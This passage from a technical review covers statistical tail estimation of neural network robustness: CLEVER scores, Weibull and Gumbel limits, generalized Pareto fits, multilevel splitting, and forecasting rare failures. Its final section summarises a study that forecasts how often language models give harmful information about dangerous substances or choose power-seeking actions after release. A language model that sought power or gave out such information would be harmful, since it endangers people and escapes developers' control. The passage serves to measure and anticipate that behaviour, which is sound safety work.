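The same paper extends the score to networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the exact gradient at the input, of size b, and an estimate of the largest curvature nearby, a. The lead after a change of size d is then at least g(x₀) − bd − ½ad², which stays positive up to

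d = (−b + √(b² + 2a g(x₀))) / a.

On a CIFAR-10 network, this version gave a higher score than the original on 82% of images for the runner-up class, but on only 24% for a random class. A higher score is an improvement only if it is still below ε*, which an estimated curvature cannot guarantee.

Later papers have sometimes confused estimates with certificates. *RDI* (2025) wrongly lists CLEVER among methods that provide provable lower bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a systematic review, places extreme value theory among the estimation methods and discusses certifiable robustness separately. A certificate requires a proven upper limit on K. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such limits and uses them in the same kind of formula, lead divided by steepness, to certify a radius for MNIST images.

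A CLEVER score should therefore not be used as a value of ε* in a robustness distribution. It also can't serve as either end of a censored interval, because it is neither a proven lower bound nor an upper bound on ε*.

### Each family fixes a tail type

Applied across inputs, extreme value theory concerns the smallest values of ε*. Its theorems for maxima apply to −ε*, since the smallest ε* is the largest −ε*. The limiting distribution for minima of ε* is then a mirrored Gumbel or an ordinary Weibull.

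For the Weibull family the calculation is exact. The smallest of n values exceeds x if all of them do, which has probability

exp(−n(x/λ)^k).

The minimum of several independent draws from a Weibull distribution is also Weibull, with the same shape k and a smaller scale. The log-logistic and gamma distributions also have power-law lower tails, so their minima, suitably rescaled, approach a Weibull distribution as the number of draws grows.

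By contrast, the minimum of n log-normal values has a Gumbel limit. Its logarithm is the minimum of n normal values, which has a Gumbel limit and varies less and less as n grows. The exponential function is nearly linear over a narrow range, so taking the exponential preserves that limit. CLEVER's argument does not account for such cases, where ε* cannot fall below zero but the limit for its minima has no endpoint.

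| Family, with network A's quartiles | Limit for minima | ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | Weibull | −1/k = −0.43 |
| Log-logistic | Weibull | −1/β = −0.31 |
| Gamma | Weibull | −1/a = −0.23 |
| Log-normal | Gumbel | 0 |
| Normal | Gumbel | 0 |

Choosing the log-normal therefore sets ξ to zero regardless of the data. With a Weibull, ξ depends on the data, but mostly on typical inputs, because they largely determine k. If correctly classified inputs lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary, so that F(ε) is proportional to ε near zero, the true ξ is −1. None of the fitted curves in the table has this value.

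### Fitting the tail alone

A generalized Pareto fit lets the fragile inputs determine the tail. The analyst chooses a threshold u, such as the 10% quantile, and computes the shortfall u − ε* for every input below it. With ξ and σ fitted to these shortfalls, the lower tail is

F(ε) ≈ F(u) (1 + ξ(u − ε)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

A lower threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer values to fit. With 100 inputs and a 10% threshold, only ten values remain. In network A, the threshold is 0.0215 and the smallest of 100 values is typically near 0.011, so the ten values fall within about five steps of a 0.002 grid. The likelihood can use interval probabilities as before, but one wide verification gap now affects a tenth of the fitted values.

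Ten values give only a rough estimate of the shape parameter ξ. The usual large-sample formula for its standard error is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is now the number of values below the threshold. With ten values and ξ near −0.4, the standard error is about 0.2, though the formula is unreliable for such a small sample.

The limiting type is also a poor guide to the tail's shape at such thresholds. The generalized Pareto curve that passes through network A's exact 10%, 5% and 1% quantiles has a ξ of about −0.42, although the limit for a log-normal is zero. The same procedure gives −0.46 for the Weibull with the same quartiles. At this threshold, the two families have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in how far the values spread below it.

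The curve for network A gives a 0.1% margin of 0.0094, close to the correct value of 0.0087. However, the curve's endpoint is 0.0074, which implies that no input has a smaller critical size, when about one input in 3,000 does in network A.

### The trouble with endpoints

Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, met the same difficulty when studying the largest errors of a network trained to approximate the price of a financial contract. These errors have a finite maximum, so ξ cannot be positive, but standard estimators often give positive values. Junike and Oesting first estimate the largest possible error from the sorted data and then compute ξ with a formula that always gives a negative number.

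A study tested extreme value theory on 100 test sets of 100,000 points each, fitting the tail of the error distribution to the 270 largest errors in each set. The estimated probabilities were accurate for errors that occur between 0.25% and 0.01% of the time. They were unreliable for rarer errors because the estimate of the largest possible error was too uncertain.

About ten errors in a set of 100,000 points lie beyond the 0.01% level, so the method became unreliable before it reached the end of the data. Measuring ε* for 100,000 inputs, at three and a half hours each, would take about 40 years of processor time.

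For ε* the analyst has one advantage, because the endpoint cannot lie below zero and there is a reason to place it exactly there: a network that makes errors probably has correctly classified inputs very close to its decision boundary. With the endpoint at zero, Junike and Oesting's formula for ξ reduces to −m, where m is the average of ln(u/ε*) over the values below the threshold. The tail becomes a power law with a single parameter,

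F(ε) ≈ F(u) (ε/u)^(1/m).

For network A and a 10% threshold, m is 0.237 on average. The estimated 1% margin is then 0.0125 instead of 0.0127, and the estimated 0.1% margin is 0.0072 instead of 0.0087. Both estimates are slightly too low, which is safer than being too high.

With ten values, a 95% interval for the 0.1% margin runs from about 0.002 to 0.011, even with the threshold treated as known. The log-normal interval from all 100 inputs was less than half as wide, at 0.0066 to 0.0107. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty about the tail, since it contains the 0.1% margins of all three families compared in the previous section. With 1,000 inputs and the same threshold, it would narrow to 0.0056 to 0.0087, with network A's true value right at the edge. The analyst should therefore lower the threshold as the sample grows.

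Tail fits can also miss a fragile subgroup. Haxholli and Lorenzi describe an equal mixture of a distribution with a heavy upper tail and a normal distribution with a much larger mean. In a limited sample, the largest values may all come from the normal distribution, even though the heavy tail determines the true extremes. They propose estimating ξ separately for each component and using the largest estimate, corrected for the tendency of the largest of many noisy estimates to be too high. For robustness, the components could be classes or networks trained with different seeds, but each would need enough measurements for its own tail fit.

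### Reaching rare failures by sampling

If new cases are cheap to generate, an analyst can produce rare failures instead of extrapolating to them. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* does this for random changes to one input. Its method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones:

1. Draw 10,000 random changes within the permitted size. For each, compute the output of the strongest rival class minus that of the correct class, which is negative until the network makes an error.
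2. Choose a level that the highest 10% of the draws reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the remaining draws until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by a random walk that never goes back below the level.
4. Repeat with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of draws that reached each one.

If 10% of the draws pass each of six levels and 30% of the last set cause an error, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. The analyst also gets examples of the failures. If no failure exists, the levels would keep rising without ever reaching zero, so the program stops and reports a probability of zero once the estimate falls below a preset minimum.

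One test used 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A verifier had already shown that 172 of them could fail. Splitting found a failure for each of these in about three seconds per run. Ordinary sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes and missed eight of the rarest failures. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters.

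This requires no tail family, because each factor in the product is a proportion the program can count. But the result is a probability under random changes, not ε*, and the paper acknowledges that the distance to the nearest adversarial example may matter more against an effective adversary.

In principle, splitting could also search for fragile inputs, using a model that generates images and −ε* as the quantity to increase. But this would take too long with verified values of ε*. The car experiment moved each of its 10,000 draws 1,000 times per level. At three and a half hours per measurement, one such level would take about 4,000 years of processor time.

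### Tail forecasts for language models

A recent study tested tail extrapolation across inputs on a large scale, though not for ε*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how often a language model will misbehave after release, when it receives far more queries than its developers could test. For each query they measured the probability p that the model's output shows a given unwanted behaviour. They then converted it to the score

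ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assumed that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score is then roughly a straight line at the upper end. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a test set and extended it.

The main experiments concerned harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues applied the method to 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries. They did this for four models (two versions of Claude and their base models). For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

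| Forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the new queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a chosen level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such output, with one output per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, so the forecasts of the highest p were rough, although 72% were within a factor of ten. The tail fit was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

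Both methods assume the same type of tail, because a normal distribution also has a Gumbel limit. The tail fit did better because it used only the highest scores, while the log-normal fit relied on typical queries. Averaging the forecasts over many random test sets halved the tail fit's error for the share of queries but hardly changed the log-normal fit's error. Much of the tail fit's error therefore came from chance variation in the ten values it used, while the log-normal fit's error was mostly a consistent bias.

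The tail fit's advantage over the log-normal depended on the number of test queries. With 100 queries and a forecast for 10,000, the average error was 2.15 for the tail fit and 2.10 for the log-normal. With 1,000 queries, the errors were 1.29 and 2.03. Ten values from a sample of 100 were too few to make the tail fit more accurate here, and a 10% threshold also leaves ten values in a typical robustness study.

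In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under many system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. All the test queries came from the same source as the queries used in the forecast. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their queries in response to the model, and their forecasts have no uncertainty intervals.

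They could check the forecasts because computing p usually takes only one pass through the model. Verifying ε* for 10,000 images would take about four years of processor time even for a small MNIST network, though a large cluster could do it. Attack distances take much less computation. An analyst could fit the tail to 100 of them, forecast the smallest distance among 10,000 new images, and run the attack on those images to measure the forecast's error. An accurate forecast would support the method for attack distances, but the tail of ε* could still be different.
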